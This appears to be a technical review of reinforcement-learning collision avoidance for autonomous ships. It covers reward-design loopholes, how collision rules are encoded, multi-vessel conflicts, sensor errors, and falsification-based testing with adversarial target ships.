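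Neither of the port studies shows whether forgetting took place. Mao and colleagues tested their boats only under the settings of the final stage. Lin and colleagues report 96.2% success for Los Angeles but do not make clear whether they tested the finished policy or the policy from the end of stage one. Serious forgetting is unlikely if they tested the finished policy. Otherwise, the policy they propose to put on board has no published score in open water. Testing the finished policy on the Los Angeles encounters would settle the question.

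## Failures caused by rewards, other ships and sensor errors

A policy that retains every skill from its training curriculum can still be dangerous. Its reward may favour the wrong behaviour, its duties to several ships may conflict, other crews may act unlike the ships in training, or its sensor data on traffic may be wrong. Researchers can use a simulator to change one of these causes while holding the rest fixed. They have tested some of the causes this way, but the case for the others rests only on reasoning about how the training works.

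### A reward that pays for waiting

Lin and colleagues print the formula for their harbour reward, so anyone can check what it favours. At each step the vessel receives

$$r_t = \cos(\psi - \psi_d) + \lambda_{\text{dist}}\,(D_{t-1} - D_t) + r_{\text{reg}} + r_{\text{prox}}.$$

The vessel's heading is $\psi$ and the direction of the goal is $\psi_d$, so the first term is +1 when the bow points straight at the goal. The second term rewards reducing the distance $D$ to the goal, the third concerns the collision rules, and the fourth penalises coming too close to another vessel. The episode ends with a reward of +1 for arrival, −1 for a collision or for leaving navigable water, and −0.6 for running out of time. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.99.

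Pointing at the goal for 100 steps is therefore worth

$$\sum_{k=0}^{99} 0.99^k = \frac{1-0.99^{100}}{0.01} \approx 63,$$

while arriving is worth at most 1. On these figures, a vessel about to arrive does better to stop just short with her bow towards the goal. Each step of waiting earns another point and takes only 1% off the value of the arrival bonus. A larger $\lambda_{\text{dist}}$ would not remove the incentive, because a vessel just short of the goal has already collected almost all the reward for progress. The trick does require her to stop or creep, since a vessel sailing in circles would point away from the goal as often as towards it. Lin and colleagues' policy commands forward speed, so waiting seems possible.

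The average voyage in the Rotterdam tests lasted about 110 steps. A vessel that pointed at the goal throughout and arrived on step 110 would earn a combined reward of about 67 for heading and arrival. If the time limit were 220 steps, a vessel that waited until time ran out would earn about 89.

The printed formula implies that waiting can earn more reward than arriving, but nobody has shown the trained policy exploiting this. The policy reached its goal in most voyages, so either it never learned to exploit the loophole or the software uses weights that the formula omits. The paper gives no values for $\lambda_{\text{dist}}$ or for the rule and proximity terms, and it shows no weight on heading. With a heading weight $w$, waiting forever would be worth $100w$, so arriving would be worth more only if $w$ were below 0.01. Some Rotterdam voyages ended in neither arrival nor collision, which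 could reflect a reward for waiting or ordinary caution in heavy traffic.

### A reward that pays for gambling

Shrinking the heading term exposes a different fault, in the terminal rewards. Suppose the term is small enough to ignore, and a vessel in a crowded basin can either wait until time runs out or dash through a gap with probability $p$ of a collision. The expected terminal reward is $(1-p) - p = 1 - 2p$ for dashing and −0.6 for waiting, so dashing is the better choice whenever $p$ is below 0.8.

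Discounting lowers that figure somewhat, because the penalty for running out of time counts for less the later it comes. If the dash would end after 50 steps and the time limit after 100, the break-even chance of collision is about 68%. No harbour authority would accept either number. To lower the undiscounted figure to 1% without changing the other two rewards, the designer would need a collision penalty of about 159 instead of 1.

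The heading term hides this fault when it is used at its full published weight. A collision ends the episode, so the agent loses up to one point for each remaining step, which deters it much more than the −1 penalty. The heading term therefore rewards waiting but also provides most of the incentive to avoid collisions, so a designer who reduces it must also raise the collision penalty.

A similar calculation applies to other rewards. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty*, trained policies for a simulated boat 2 m long. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who simulated voyages in the Indian Ocean.) Their reward is 200 for arrival, −300 for a collision and −50 for running out of time, so the break-even chance of collision is 50%. The boat also earns 30 points for each metre of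 progress. A boat waiting 15 m from the goal can therefore gain another 450 points by going, which raises the break-even to about 74%.

Neither study reports a policy that took this risk. A simple check would be to compare the collision rate shortly before the time limit with the rate earlier in the voyage, in similar traffic. A rise towards the end would suggest that the policy had learned to take the risk.

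### Collision rules as prices

Lin and colleagues describe the COLREGs as "hard regulatory constraints", but their reward formula includes the rules as one of four terms added together. A hard constraint would exclude a forbidden manoeuvre whatever its other rewards, whereas a reward term only penalises it. Elsewhere they say, more accurately, that the reward guides the vessel without explicit execution of the rules.

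The rule term also applies only when another vessel enters own ship's domain. The paper does not give the size of that domain. If the domain is small, the term does not encourage the early action that Rule 16 requires.

Lin and colleagues tested how the combination of reward terms affects performance. Policies trained with only the distance reward or only the rule reward succeeded 6 to 12% less often than those trained with the full reward, which also produced passing distances about 25% larger. The choice of terms therefore affects safety, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of any particular weight.

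A reward formula can also differ from its author's description of it. Waltz and Okhrin write that their rule term penalises the ship for not turning right in a head-on meeting or when a target crosses from starboard. But the formula penalises only a turn to the left, so a ship that holds her course receives no penalty from it. The incentive to turn has to come from their separate penalty for collision risk. That penalty was evidently enough in their tests, because the trained policy turned right in such encounters.

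Zhang and colleagues' reward has no term for the navigation rules, which makes their study a useful baseline. With three to ten other ships present, the policy complied with the rules in about 49% of head-on and give-way crossing events. A separate component that nudges the boat to starboard raised this to about 52%. To count as compliant, a manoeuvre had to be timely and substantial, keep a safe distance, resolve the encounter and pass on a valid side. This standard is demanding, but a policy that fails it half the time would confuse nearby crews. Learning to avoid collisions evidently does not teach a policy the conventions that crews use to recognise what another vessel is about to do.

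### Repairing a reward by watching the ship

In 2021, Larsen and colleagues described unusually openly how a reward went wrong during development. They reasoned that the rules exist to reduce risk, so they used a collision-risk index between 0 and 1 as a stand-in for Rules 14 to 16. At every step, the policy receives a penalty of ten times the index for each ship within sensor range. A further weight then balances this penalty against the reward for following the route.

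The first index combined DCPA, TCPA, distance and bearing, and rated ships to starboard as riskier. It did not discourage own ship enough from crossing ahead of others, so Larsen and colleagues added a fifth quantity, the share of the target's speed directed towards own ship. In the worked crossing from the first section, that share is 0.51. With its weight of 0.2, it adds about 0.10 to the index, or about one point of penalty per step. When a target is moving away, the share is negative and lowers the index, which makes passing astern more attractive.

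They also set a uniform distance at which a ship began to count as risky. This distance had varied with the ship's bearing by a factor of 4.4, and ships from some directions had attracted too little penalty. They had started with weights suggested in the literature, which emphasise DCPA and TCPA, but had to shift weight to bearing, distance and approach speed before the policy behaved as they wanted.

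The repaired index still has gaps. It uses the target's direction of travel but not its speed, so the new term treats a fast ferry and a slow barge on the same heading alike. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that faster ships pose a higher risk but leave this outside their scope. The index also does not require own ship to hold its course when it is the stand-on vessel. The researchers found the original faults by watching the ship misbehave in ordinary encounters, a method likely to miss a fault that appears only in one encounter in ten thousand.

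### A second ship in the crossing

The worked crossing involved a single target, 1,000 m ahead and 600 m to starboard, which crossed own ship's path from right to left. This example adds a vessel 300 m to starboard and 120 m behind own ship's beam, heading north at the same 10 knots. The parallel vessel stays 323 m from own ship as long as both hold their course. The table gives the closest distance to each vessel for four actions, assuming that own ship can change course or speed instantly and that the other two keep their course and speed.

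| Own ship's action | Crossing target | Parallel vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Hold course and speed | 0 m | 323 m |
| Turn 45° to starboard | 594 m | 4 m |
| Turn 45° to port | 743 m | 323 m |
| Halve speed | 384 m | 300 m |

The starboard turn was the better choice with one target, but now it leads to a collision with the parallel vessel 82 seconds later. Rule 8 recommends a change of course only if it "does not result in another close-quarters situation". The port turn keeps the largest distances from the other vessels, but it puts own ship ahead of the crossing target's bow, and in a channel it may also take own ship into oncoming traffic. Slowing down keeps own ship at least 300 m from both vessels. Waltz and Okhrin's policy could not choose to slow down, because their tanker's engine power is fixed.

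The example also shows a gap in how programs classify encounters. After the starboard turn, own ship has the parallel vessel on her starboard side and their courses converge at 45 degrees, so Rule 15 makes own ship the give-way vessel. Under the angles in Waltz and Okhrin's program, however, the pair fits none of the four encounter types, so the program assigns no duty and the policy receives no information about which ship must give way. The policy still has some incentive to keep clear, because the penalty for collision risk applies and their training includes ships on similar courses.

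Duties can also contradict each other. If a third ship approaches from port while the crossing target approaches from starboard, own ship must hold its course for the ship to port and keep out of the way of the ship to starboard, and it cannot do both. Rules 13 to 17 define duties between two vessels, and Waltz and Okhrin call them insufficiently defined for encounters with several vessels. A crew would fall back on good seamanship or agree a plan by radio, but a learned policy's action depends only on the balance of penalties from its training.

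That balance depends on how the penalties are combined, which designers chose with few ships in mind. Waltz and Okhrin add up the penalties for all ships present. The penalty for turning left is 0.33 per step for each ship that requires a right turn, so with two such ships it is 0.65. The risk penalty for any one ship still outside own ship's domain is at most 0.29, so at that step the reward favours turning right, even towards a third ship, over turning left into clear water. A ship inside the domain incurs a penalty of 2.9 per step, so a policy that looks far enough ahead can avoid the mistake, but only if it has learned to predict that outcome with several ships present.

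Adding up penalties can also make a policy too cautious. In this reward, ten ships that each have a low risk score of 0.1 bring a total penalty of 0.93 per step, more than three times the maximum for a single ship outside the domain. Larsen and colleagues also add up penalties, so ten ships with an index of 0.1 bring the same penalty as one with the highest possible index. A policy might then avoid an anchorage full of mildly relevant ships more strongly than it avoids one vessel on a collision course, and might stop or take a long detour. The voyages that timed out in Lin and colleagues' Rotterdam tests fit this explanation, but no experiment in these studies tests it separately from other causes.

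The same sums could also make the policy act late. If dangers to port and starboard carry similar penalties, holding course may score best until one of the ships is very close. This too is only an argument, and Lin and colleagues' plotted tracks suggest the opposite in crossings, where avoidance began earlier with four scripted vessels than with two. The simplest way to detect late action would be to measure how long before the closest approach the policy first acts, but they give no figures for this.

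### How recurrent policies handle several ships

According to Waltz and Okhrin, many earlier policies either considered only the ship with the highest collision risk or needed separate training for each possible number of ships. In the example above, a policy that considered only the riskiest ship would have ignored the parallel vessel until the turn towards it had begun.

In 2022 Waltz and Okhrin proposed a network that accepts any number of ships. One recurrent part processes the ships in order of rising collision risk. Another part combines the result with those from the two previous time steps. The policy can therefore account for a less urgent vessel while avoiding a more urgent one, if its training included such situations.

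In tests of the learned method on the Imazu problems, a standard set of encounters of which 18 involve several ships, no target ship entered own ship's domain. Two conventional methods did worse. One, which treats obstacles as sources of repelling forces, collided in two cases that began with a pair of ships close together. The other, the velocity obstacle method, rules out velocities that would lead to a collision if the other ships held theirs. It avoided collisions but crossed ahead of other ships in three cases.

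In five of the cases, the learned policy made a large turn to starboard to let the traffic pass, which Waltz and Okhrin regard as an advanced manoeuvre. This is a weakness in a harbour, because the turn needs open water to starboard, and a ship that keeps to the starboard side of a narrow channel, as Rule 9 requires, usually has a bank there. Waltz and Okhrin also repeated the training 15 times and found similar learning curves, but they tested the policy from only one run in the encounters.

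They then gave the same policy to four ships, and later to eight, all heading for the centre of the area and timed to arrive at the same moment. Every ship turned right, followed a curved path round the middle and reached the opposite side. Training had included encounters with at most three ships, none of which changed course. The result is impressive, but it depends on all eight ships turning the same way. The test does not show how the others would respond if one sailed straight across, as ships did in training.

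### Ships that behave differently from those in training

A policy learns which actions work well among the particular ships it trains with. Lin and colleagues' scripted ships follow the rules, so a stand-on vessel can hold its course safely almost every time, and the policy gets little or no practice with a give-way vessel that fails to act. Rule 17 allows and eventually requires the stand-on vessel to act in that case. A policy trained this way may keep its ship on course too long when a yacht's crew has not noticed the ship.

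Waltz and Okhrin's training has the opposite bias, because its target ships never yield and the policy learns to avoid everyone. A policy like this can undo another crew's correct manoeuvre, even though avoiding everyone seems safer. In a mirror image of the worked crossing, the target comes from port and must give way. If the target turns 45 degrees to starboard to pass astern while own ship holds her course and speed, the two pass 289 m apart. If own ship also halves her speed, as she might have learned to do for ships that never yield, the distance falls to 128 m. If own ship slowed and the target held her course and speed, they would pass 384 m apart. Each action is reasonable on its own, but together they partly cancel out. Rule 17 is meant to prevent this by keeping the stand-on vessel predictable.

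In Lin and colleagues' joint training, all the controlled vessels run copies of one policy, so the policy also comes to depend on how its copies behave. Where the rules allow a choice, such as which vessel waits outside a narrow entrance, the copies can learn a convention that no human crew knows about. The policy may learn to rely on other vessels starting to turn at a certain distance, because every copy does, and then leave too little room for a crew that turns later.

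Collisions rose 40% when Lin and colleagues gave each vessel a separate policy, which is consistent with this worry but does not confirm it. Each policy had to deal with partners that were not copies of it, but it also had less experience to learn from, and either difference could explain the rise.

The argument that learned policies rely on cooperative traffic therefore remains untested in these studies. Lin and colleagues did not test their policy among ships that break the rules. Waltz and Okhrin's single-ship and Imazu encounters include ships that fail to give way, because the targets sail straight on as they did in training. But none of the targets turns the wrong way, and testing a policy trained among ships that never yield cannot show how one trained among rule-keeping ships would cope with rule-breakers. An experiment could isolate the effect by keeping the port, weather and number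 of vessels fixed while replacing a growing share of the traffic. Some replacements could run policies from a separate training run, and others could give way late or not at all. If collisions rose sharply with the first group, the policy would be relying on habits shared by its copies. A rise only with the second group would mean that it relies on other ships keeping the rules.

Recorded traffic includes real human habits that scripted ships lack, such as early turns and uneven speeds. Larsen and colleagues tested their policy against recorded AIS tracks in three parts of the Trondheim Fjord area, including an entrance with heavy two-way traffic and an archipelago with hundreds of small islands. The recorded vessels do not react to own ship, because it was not there when the tracks were recorded. The study shows selected tracks in which the policy coped well, but it gives no collision rates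 for these waters.

### Missing, false and hidden contacts

The policies described so far act on sensor readings as given, so a small error can make them misjudge an encounter. In the worked crossing, a target that reports 6 knots appears to be on a collision course, but if its true speed is 5 knots, it will pass 89 m away. The opposite error can make a ship on a collision course appear to pass 89 m clear. An error of one knot, or about 0.5 m/s, shifts the predicted position by about 100 m over the 194 seconds to closest approach. Predictions improve as the ships draw closer, but the ships then have less time to manoeuvre.

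Missing reports are a more basic problem. Waltz and Okhrin's policy gets its information about other ships only from AIS, and they acknowledge that it cannot detect vessels without AIS equipment. The network's memory covers only the current observation and the two before it, taken 3 seconds apart. If a ship's reports stop and no other software fills the gap, the policy's input contains no sign of the ship nine seconds after its last report. Waltz and Okhrin present the memory as protection against delayed and noisy data, but none of their three sets of test encounters includes delays, noise or lost reports.

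False reports can be as harmful as missing ones. Suppose the crossing target in the two-ship example is only an error in the AIS data. Own ship turns to starboard to avoid it and heads for the real vessel on that side. A policy with a longer memory, such as Lin and colleagues', might keep avoiding the false target for a while after the report disappears. None of these studies tests false targets, so their effect on learned policies is inferred here from the policies' design.

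Processing the sensor data before it reaches the policy can also remove small craft. Larsen and colleagues divide the view around the vessel into sectors. For each sector, a program calculates how far own ship could advance, given her width, and passes that single distance to the policy. A kayak with plenty of room beside it does not block the way, so the sector can appear open to the full sensor range. Larsen and colleagues noticed this and added the speed of the nearest moving obstacle in each sector. But a stationary kayak has a speed of zero, which is also the value the policy receives for a sector with no moving obstacles. The input for a sector with a kayak in it can therefore be identical to the input for open water, and more training could not teach the policy to tell the two apart.

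### An experiment with unreliable tracks

Zhang and colleagues tested sensor error directly. In their simulator, a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects, estimates each ship's position and speed from noisy measurements. It also calculates the likely size of its own errors. When the sensor is noisier or slower than the filter was set up for, that calculation is wrong, and the policy acts on a poor estimate whose stated error is too small.

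Their remedy compares the error the filter claims, $P^f$, with an estimate of its real error, $\hat{P}^m$. The second figure comes from how far new measurements differ from the filter's predictions. The comparison produces a trust factor for each ship,

$$t = \frac{1}{\lVert P^f - \hat{P}^m \rVert + 1},$$

which is 1 when the two agree and falls towards 0 as they diverge. A normalised difference of 3, for example, gives a factor of 0.25. Training uses the lowest factor among the ships that currently pose a risk. It multiplies the critic's training error by this number, so experience from unreliable tracks has less influence on what the critic learns. The factor affects the policy only through training. In the published algorithm it is not among the policy's inputs, so the finished policy does not receive it as a warning that a track has become unreliable.

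Zhang and colleagues placed the boat in a 32 m by 32 m area with three to six other ships. For one 3-second period in each run, they multiplied the variance of the measurement noise by 100, which makes typical errors ten times larger, and delayed the measurements by 2 seconds. The filter did not account for either change. Because of the delay alone, a ship moving at the boat's average speed of 1.27 m/s would be about 2.5 m from its reported position, more than a hull length. They trained each learning method five times and tested each resulting policy in 800 episodes.

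| Method | Success | Collisions | Spread of success between training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-weighted PPO | 91.4% | 8.5% | 4.2 points |
| PPO with a critic that estimates its own uncertainty | 86.1% | 13.7% | 12.6 points |
| Lag-U | 82.0% | 17.7% | 2.9 points |
| Standard PPO | 79.7% | 20.2% | 11.6 points |
| DRL-VO | 76.5% | 23.5% | 2.7 points |

Lag-U and DRL-VO are other learning methods, and the spread is the standard deviation over the five runs. Trust weighting cut collisions by more than half compared with standard PPO, a statistically significant difference. Its advantage over the second method in the table was not statistically significant, so most of the benefit might come from a critic that estimates its own uncertainty, with the trust factor adding less. The smaller spread is still encouraging, because a developer installs only one policy and the result with standard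 PPO depended heavily on the training run.

The study does not show how many of these collisions the bad measurements caused, because it gives no results for the same encounters with accurate tracks. The policy may cope with the three-second sensor fault and still collide in 8.5% of runs because the water is crowded. Running the same encounters without the fault would show how much each contributes. In denser tests with ten ships, more than in training, the success rate was 82.0% even with a safety filter added.

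The fault is also mild by harbour standards. The boat covers slightly less than two boat lengths in 3 seconds. No ship disappears from the measurements or is hidden behind another, and there are no false detections. The ships also sail straight at constant speed, as the Kalman filter assumes. A ferry turning towards its berth would break that assumption even with a perfect sensor. Zhang and colleagues list turning and accelerating ships as future work.

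## Searching for encounters that make the policy fail

Heiberg, Larsen and colleagues found the faults in their reward by watching the ship, but finding rarer faults takes more tests than anyone can watch. If a policy fails in a fraction $p$ of random encounters, the chance that $n$ independent tests show no failure is $(1-p)^n$. A policy that fails 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of showing no failure in 100 episodes, the number those researchers ran for each type of encounter. A tester needs about 30,000 random runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 encounters.

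Published tests have usually been far smaller. *On the Verification and Validation of AI Navigation Algorithms* (Porres, Azimi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 132 papers on ship navigation from the previous decade. Of these, 86 reported validation by simulating 1 to 12 scenarios, 3 reported using a real or model boat, and 43 reported no validation. If a policy fails in 1% of scenarios, a test of 12 random scenarios has only an 11% chance of exposing a failure.

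The remedy proposed in the 2021 paper is to concentrate the simulations on encounters that are likely to go wrong. It uses a method from *Scenario-based Testing of a Ship Collision Avoidance System* (Porres, Azimi and Lilius, 2020), in which a neural network predicts which starting positions and speeds will be challenging. A simulator runs those scenarios, and the results train the predicting network further. The method created 6,000 scenarios for a collision-avoidance network trained by reinforcement learning, and most were challenging. The 2021 paper doesn't report how many ended in a collision, so it is better evidence for the search method than about the safety of the collision-avoidance network.

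Falsification is an automated search for a scenario in which a system breaks a stated requirement. It works best when a program can measure how close each scenario came to breaking the requirement, because the search can then use the closest ones to choose what to try next.

### Scoring a near miss

Signal temporal logic is a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its basic statements are inequalities, such as "the distance is more than 300 m". Operators then specify when a statement must hold: $\mathbf{G}$ means always and $\mathbf{F}$ means at some point, and either can carry a time interval. A minimum passing distance of 300 m, for example, becomes

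$$\varphi = \mathbf{G}\,(d(t) > 300), \qquad \rho = \min_t\,\big(d(t) - 300\big).$$

The robustness score $\rho$ is positive if the ship kept the rule and negative if it broke it, and its size is the margin. "Always" takes the lowest score over time, because one violation breaks the rule, and "at some point" takes the highest. "And" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign.

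Suppose own ship in the crossing example from the first section turns 45 degrees to starboard at once and then holds that course. The search varies the target's course, and the table shows what happens if the target turns to port at the same moment.

| Target's turn to port | Closest distance | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 594 m | +294 m |
| 20° | 462 m | +162 m |
| 40° | 320 m | +20 m |
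| 60° | 171 m | −129 m |

A tester who records only passes and failures learns little from the first three rows, since all of them pass. Because the scores are falling, however, a search program would keep turning the target to port, and it would find a violation on the next trial. With a real policy, the program has to simulate the whole encounter again for every trial, because own ship may respond to the target's turn.

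The failure in the last row is partly the target's fault. The target is the stand-on vessel, and it turns towards a ship on its own port side. Under Rule 17 it should avoid that turn if possible. A developer might reasonably dismiss the result, but ships do make unexpected turns. *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation* (2023) describes a simulation with recorded traffic in which a target crossing ahead at a safe distance turned to starboard towards the ship under test, and the two collided. The designer of a search therefore has to decide how badly the other vessel may behave.

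### A give-way rule that a program can check

*Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, by Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, applies this kind of search during training. They adapted formal versions of the collision rules from Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*. Their study covers two power-driven vessels on the open sea and only the cases in which own ship must give way: crossing, head-on and overtaking. With their time limits in seconds, each rule has the form

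$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{lasting encounter} \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[60,135]}\,\text{turn} \,\wedge\, \mathbf{F}_{[60,210]}\,\text{no collision course}\big).$$

Each vessel has a circular protected zone with a radius of 900 m, and two vessels are on a collision course if their zones would overlap within 420 seconds at their present courses and speeds. Once an encounter has lasted 60 seconds, own ship has 75 seconds to turn by more than 20 degrees and 150 seconds to get off the collision course. It must turn to starboard in a crossing or head-on encounter, but may turn either way when overtaking.

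These numbers would not work in a harbour. The two ships in the worked crossing start 1,166 m apart, so their protected zones already overlap. They would collide after 194 seconds, before the 210-second deadline for getting clear. The simulated vessels also cannot go slower than 5 m/s (nearly 10 knots), so they cannot stop. A harbour version would need smaller zones, shorter deadlines and probably a different rule for ships in a channel.

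The rule mixes distances, angles and speeds, so the minimum of its margins would mean little without a common unit. Müller and colleagues therefore convert every margin to seconds by dividing it by the relevant maximum for the vessel, such as its top speed or fastest rate of turn. The vessel can turn by at most 0.015 radians (about 0.86 degrees) a second. If the rule requires a turn of 20 degrees, a ship that turns 30 degrees scores about +12 seconds, and one that doesn't turn scores about −23.

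### Rules that never applied

A rule of the form "if there is an encounter, then turn" also holds when there is no encounter. A policy could therefore comply in thousands of test runs without ever having to give way. Müller and colleagues call compliance without an encounter vacuous. The ordinary robustness score does not distinguish a vacuous pass from a correct manoeuvre, because it is the higher of two numbers, one for the absence of an encounter and the other for the response.

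The program calculates the two numbers separately. Until the rule applies, the search changes the other vessel's motion to bring about an encounter. Once it applies, the search looks for scenarios in which own ship's response fails. The program adds a large penalty to every scenario in which the rule never applies, so that any real encounter ranks as a better candidate.

The other vessel, called the adversary, must obey its own rules. It may manoeuvre freely before an encounter, but once it becomes the stand-on vessel it holds its course and speed. In a lasting head-on encounter it turns about 20 degrees to starboard, holds the new course and then turns back. This restriction excludes failures like the one in the 300 m example, where the target turned towards own ship, but it also excludes the careless yacht. Because the rules cover only own ship's duty to give way, the search never tests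 what the policy does when own ship is the stand-on vessel and the other vessel fails to give way.

### Training on the failures

In each round of training, the program draws 16 starting situations at random and searches for adversary commands that make the current policy break the rule. It simulates at most 320 candidates per situation. The study compares three search methods:

- An evolution strategy called CMA-ES draws candidates from a probability distribution and reshapes it around the best ones.
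- Particle swarm optimisation moves a group of candidates through the space of possible commands, and each is pulled towards its own best result and the group's.
- Simulated annealing makes random changes to a candidate and sometimes accepts a worse result, increasingly rarely as the search goes on.

The resulting scenarios go into a pool of 1,024, where the newest replace the oldest. The policy trains with PPO on scenarios drawn at random from this pool. Unlike the stages of a fixed curriculum, these scenarios change as the policy's weaknesses change.

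For comparison, Müller and colleagues trained a baseline policy on random scenarios. They tuned the learning settings for the baseline in 90 trial runs and reused them for the other policies, so any advantage from tuning went to the baseline. They trained each type of policy ten times. The table shows the average results on 10,000 random scenarios.

| | Random training | CMA-ES | Particle swarm | Simulated annealing |
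|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule applied | 21.0% | 37.6% | 33.9% | 33.1% |
| Rule kept when it applied | 78.3% | 90.0% | 89.8% | 89.2% |
| Rule kept or never applied | 95.7% | 96.3% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Goal reached | 75.1% | 45.6% | 46.7% | 44.3% |

Training on the failures found by the searches reduced the share of give-way encounters in which the policy broke the rule from about 22% to 10–11%. The margin of compliance also improved by a statistically significant amount. All three search methods gave nearly the same result, so the choice among them seems to matter little here.

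The benefit is smaller when measured over all voyages. Of every 10,000 scenarios, the baseline broke the rule in about 430 and the other policies in 340 to 370. The rule applied to the other policies more often, which partly offset their better conduct in each encounter. The difference in overall compliance, at most 0.9 percentage points, is no larger than the typical variation between training runs. A port authority would care about the overall rate as well as the rate per encounter.

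The policies also reached their goals much less often. Müller and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between following the rules and making progress, and they observed larger evasive turns when crossing and overtaking. The time limit may also explain part of the drop. At 10 m/s, the highest speed the reward doesn't penalise, the roughly 10 km from start to goal takes about 1,000 seconds. If a voyage ends after the 80 steps of 15 seconds listed in the settings, only about 200 seconds remain for detours. The results don't separate voyages that ran out of time from those in which the protected zones overlapped, although an overlap is far more dangerous.

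A second test used 10,000 scenarios from the pools created during training. When the rule applied, the baseline followed it 35.9% of the time, compared with at least 71.7% for the policies trained on failures found by the searches. The searches had not targeted the baseline, so its poor result suggests that different policies share many weaknesses. But the comparison favours the other policies, because they had trained on scenarios of this kind, and about one-thirtieth of the test set came from each training run's own pool. The random scenarios are therefore a fairer test of improvement, even though they are easier.

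### Two ships steered towards a collision

Müller and colleagues left out a third vessel because adding one easily creates contradictory duties. *Assessing Scene Generation Techniques for Testing COLREGS-Compliance of Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (Frey, Kargén and Varró, 2025) also describes the rules as ambiguous when several ships meet. A search can still include several ships if it looks only for collisions, because a collision is a failure whichever ship had to give way.

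Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*. Their simulation connects separate models of the hull, engine, rudder and autopilot without access to their code, so a company could submit its system for testing without revealing how it works. They tested a simple hand-written program rather than a learned policy. At each decision, the program picks the most threatening ship, turns to starboard by a fixed angle and reduces power to half throttle. It cannot respond to two threats at once, a weakness the researchers knew about in advance.

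The attacker is a recurrent policy trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. It directs two target ships by giving each up to five new waypoints. Each waypoint must lie further along the route and change the direction by no more than 30 degrees. In earlier work, the attacker steered the target directly at short intervals, which could produce jerky tracks and relentless pursuit. An earlier version that used waypoints but only one target ship found near-collisions but no actual collisions.

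The method belongs to a family called adaptive stress testing, which aims to find the most probable failure:

$$\max_{x}\ \prod_t \Pr(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to a collision}.$$

Here $x_t$ is what the other ships do at step $t$, and $s_t$ is the situation then. Suppose one collision requires three manoeuvres, each with probability 0.1, so the product is 0.001. Another requires one manoeuvre with probability 0.1 and two with probability 0.8, so the product is 0.064. The second collision is 64 times as likely, so a developer should normally fix it first.

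Sitorus and colleagues take these probabilities from a bell-shaped curve centred on no change of course, which favours smooth tracks, but they also reward the targets for heading towards an interception. The collisions they found therefore involve smooth and plausible-looking tracks, but do not show that crews are likely to sail them.

The attacker caused a collision in 68 of 100 traffic situations. Over five training runs it averaged 66.8, compared with 65.2 for an attacker without memory, whose results varied more. A third attacker, trained with soft actor-critic, averaged 51.8. These scores come from the same 100 situations the attackers trained on, so they don't show how well an attacker would do in new traffic. They also don't measure how often the tested system would collide at sea, where two ships rarely coordinate to cause a collision with a third. The results don't include the number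 of collisions when the two target ships follow their original straight routes, which would be a useful comparison.

Sitorus and colleagues then changed the avoidance program so that it turned to port instead of starboard. The same attacker now caused only 19 collisions, but after further training against both versions, it caused 55. Much of the apparent improvement was therefore due to the attacker having been trained against the old program. A company that tests an updated policy with an attacker trained against an earlier version could likewise overestimate the policy's safety. Repeating the search is slow, since each training run generally took more than five days on 64 processor cores.

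### Encounters built from recorded ships

Another way to keep the search plausible is to base it on recorded traffic. In *From Vessel Trajectories to Safety-Critical Encounter Scenarios*, Sun, Zhao and Fu (2026) used a year of AIS data from a busy area of about 6 km by 4 km in the Singapore Strait. Dangerous encounters are rare in such records, so they built new ones from 1,094 tracks in one traffic stream and 2,310 in another. They generated 1,000 new tracks for each stream with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each track into a short code and turns altered codes back into tracks.

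The program then pairs 192 tracks from each stream and shifts their timing by up to five minutes in either direction, in 30-second steps, which gives about 774,000 combinations for encounters between the streams. It keeps those in which the ships come within 0.05 nautical miles (93 m) and also meet limits on DCPA and TCPA, then sorts them into crossing and head-on encounters by the angle between the ships' courses. For overtaking encounters, it pairs two tracks from the same stream.

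The generated tracks stay close to the recorded routes and cover almost the same area, so they avoid the most artificial manoeuvres. But each ship's track is sampled separately, so neither ship responds to the other. Some recorded ships were turning to avoid vessels that are absent from the new scenario, and the network may have learned those turns. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation doesn't fully capture interactive behaviour and list tests with reacting ships as future work. They have not yet used the scenarios to test an avoidance system.

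Some settings would also need checking before such a test. The period for judging an avoidance manoeuvre begins 100 seconds before the closest approach. Waltz and Okhrin's tanker, which turns at a quarter of a degree a second, could change course by only 25 degrees in that time. Two hulls could also touch in a crossing when the points that represent them are 93 m apart, because the median ship in one stream is 183 m long. Sun and colleagues describe their example encounters, at about that distance, as close but without a collision.

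A developer could combine this generator with falsification by restricting the search to the generated tracks and their timing. The failures would then involve routes and speeds that ships in that strait use. The developer could also run a second, less restricted search for failures caused by reckless crews, and report the two results separately.

### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that a policy is safe. It covers only the vessels, manoeuvres and conditions that the designer included, and it may miss failures even there. Sitorus and colleagues used three attackers, and each missed at least one collision that another found. In one traffic situation, the two PPO attackers found no collision, but the soft actor-critic attacker found one with a much larger turn. In another, only the attacker without memory failed. In a third, only the soft actor-critic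 attacker failed. In some other situations, no attacker could have caused a collision because the targets were too slow or too far away. A proof would have to cover every behaviour the stated model allows, which is much harder for a complicated ship.

Testers also need to know how much of the possible traffic they have covered. *Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems* recommends that a scenario generator search for poor performance and ultimately establish sufficient coverage. *Automatic traffic scenarios generation for autonomous ships collision avoidance system testing* (2022) sorts traffic situations into groups and keeps the riskiest from each, which prevents a search from returning many versions of the same crossing. The selection still depends on how risk is measured, and a learned policy can fail in an encounter that looks easy to a mariner.

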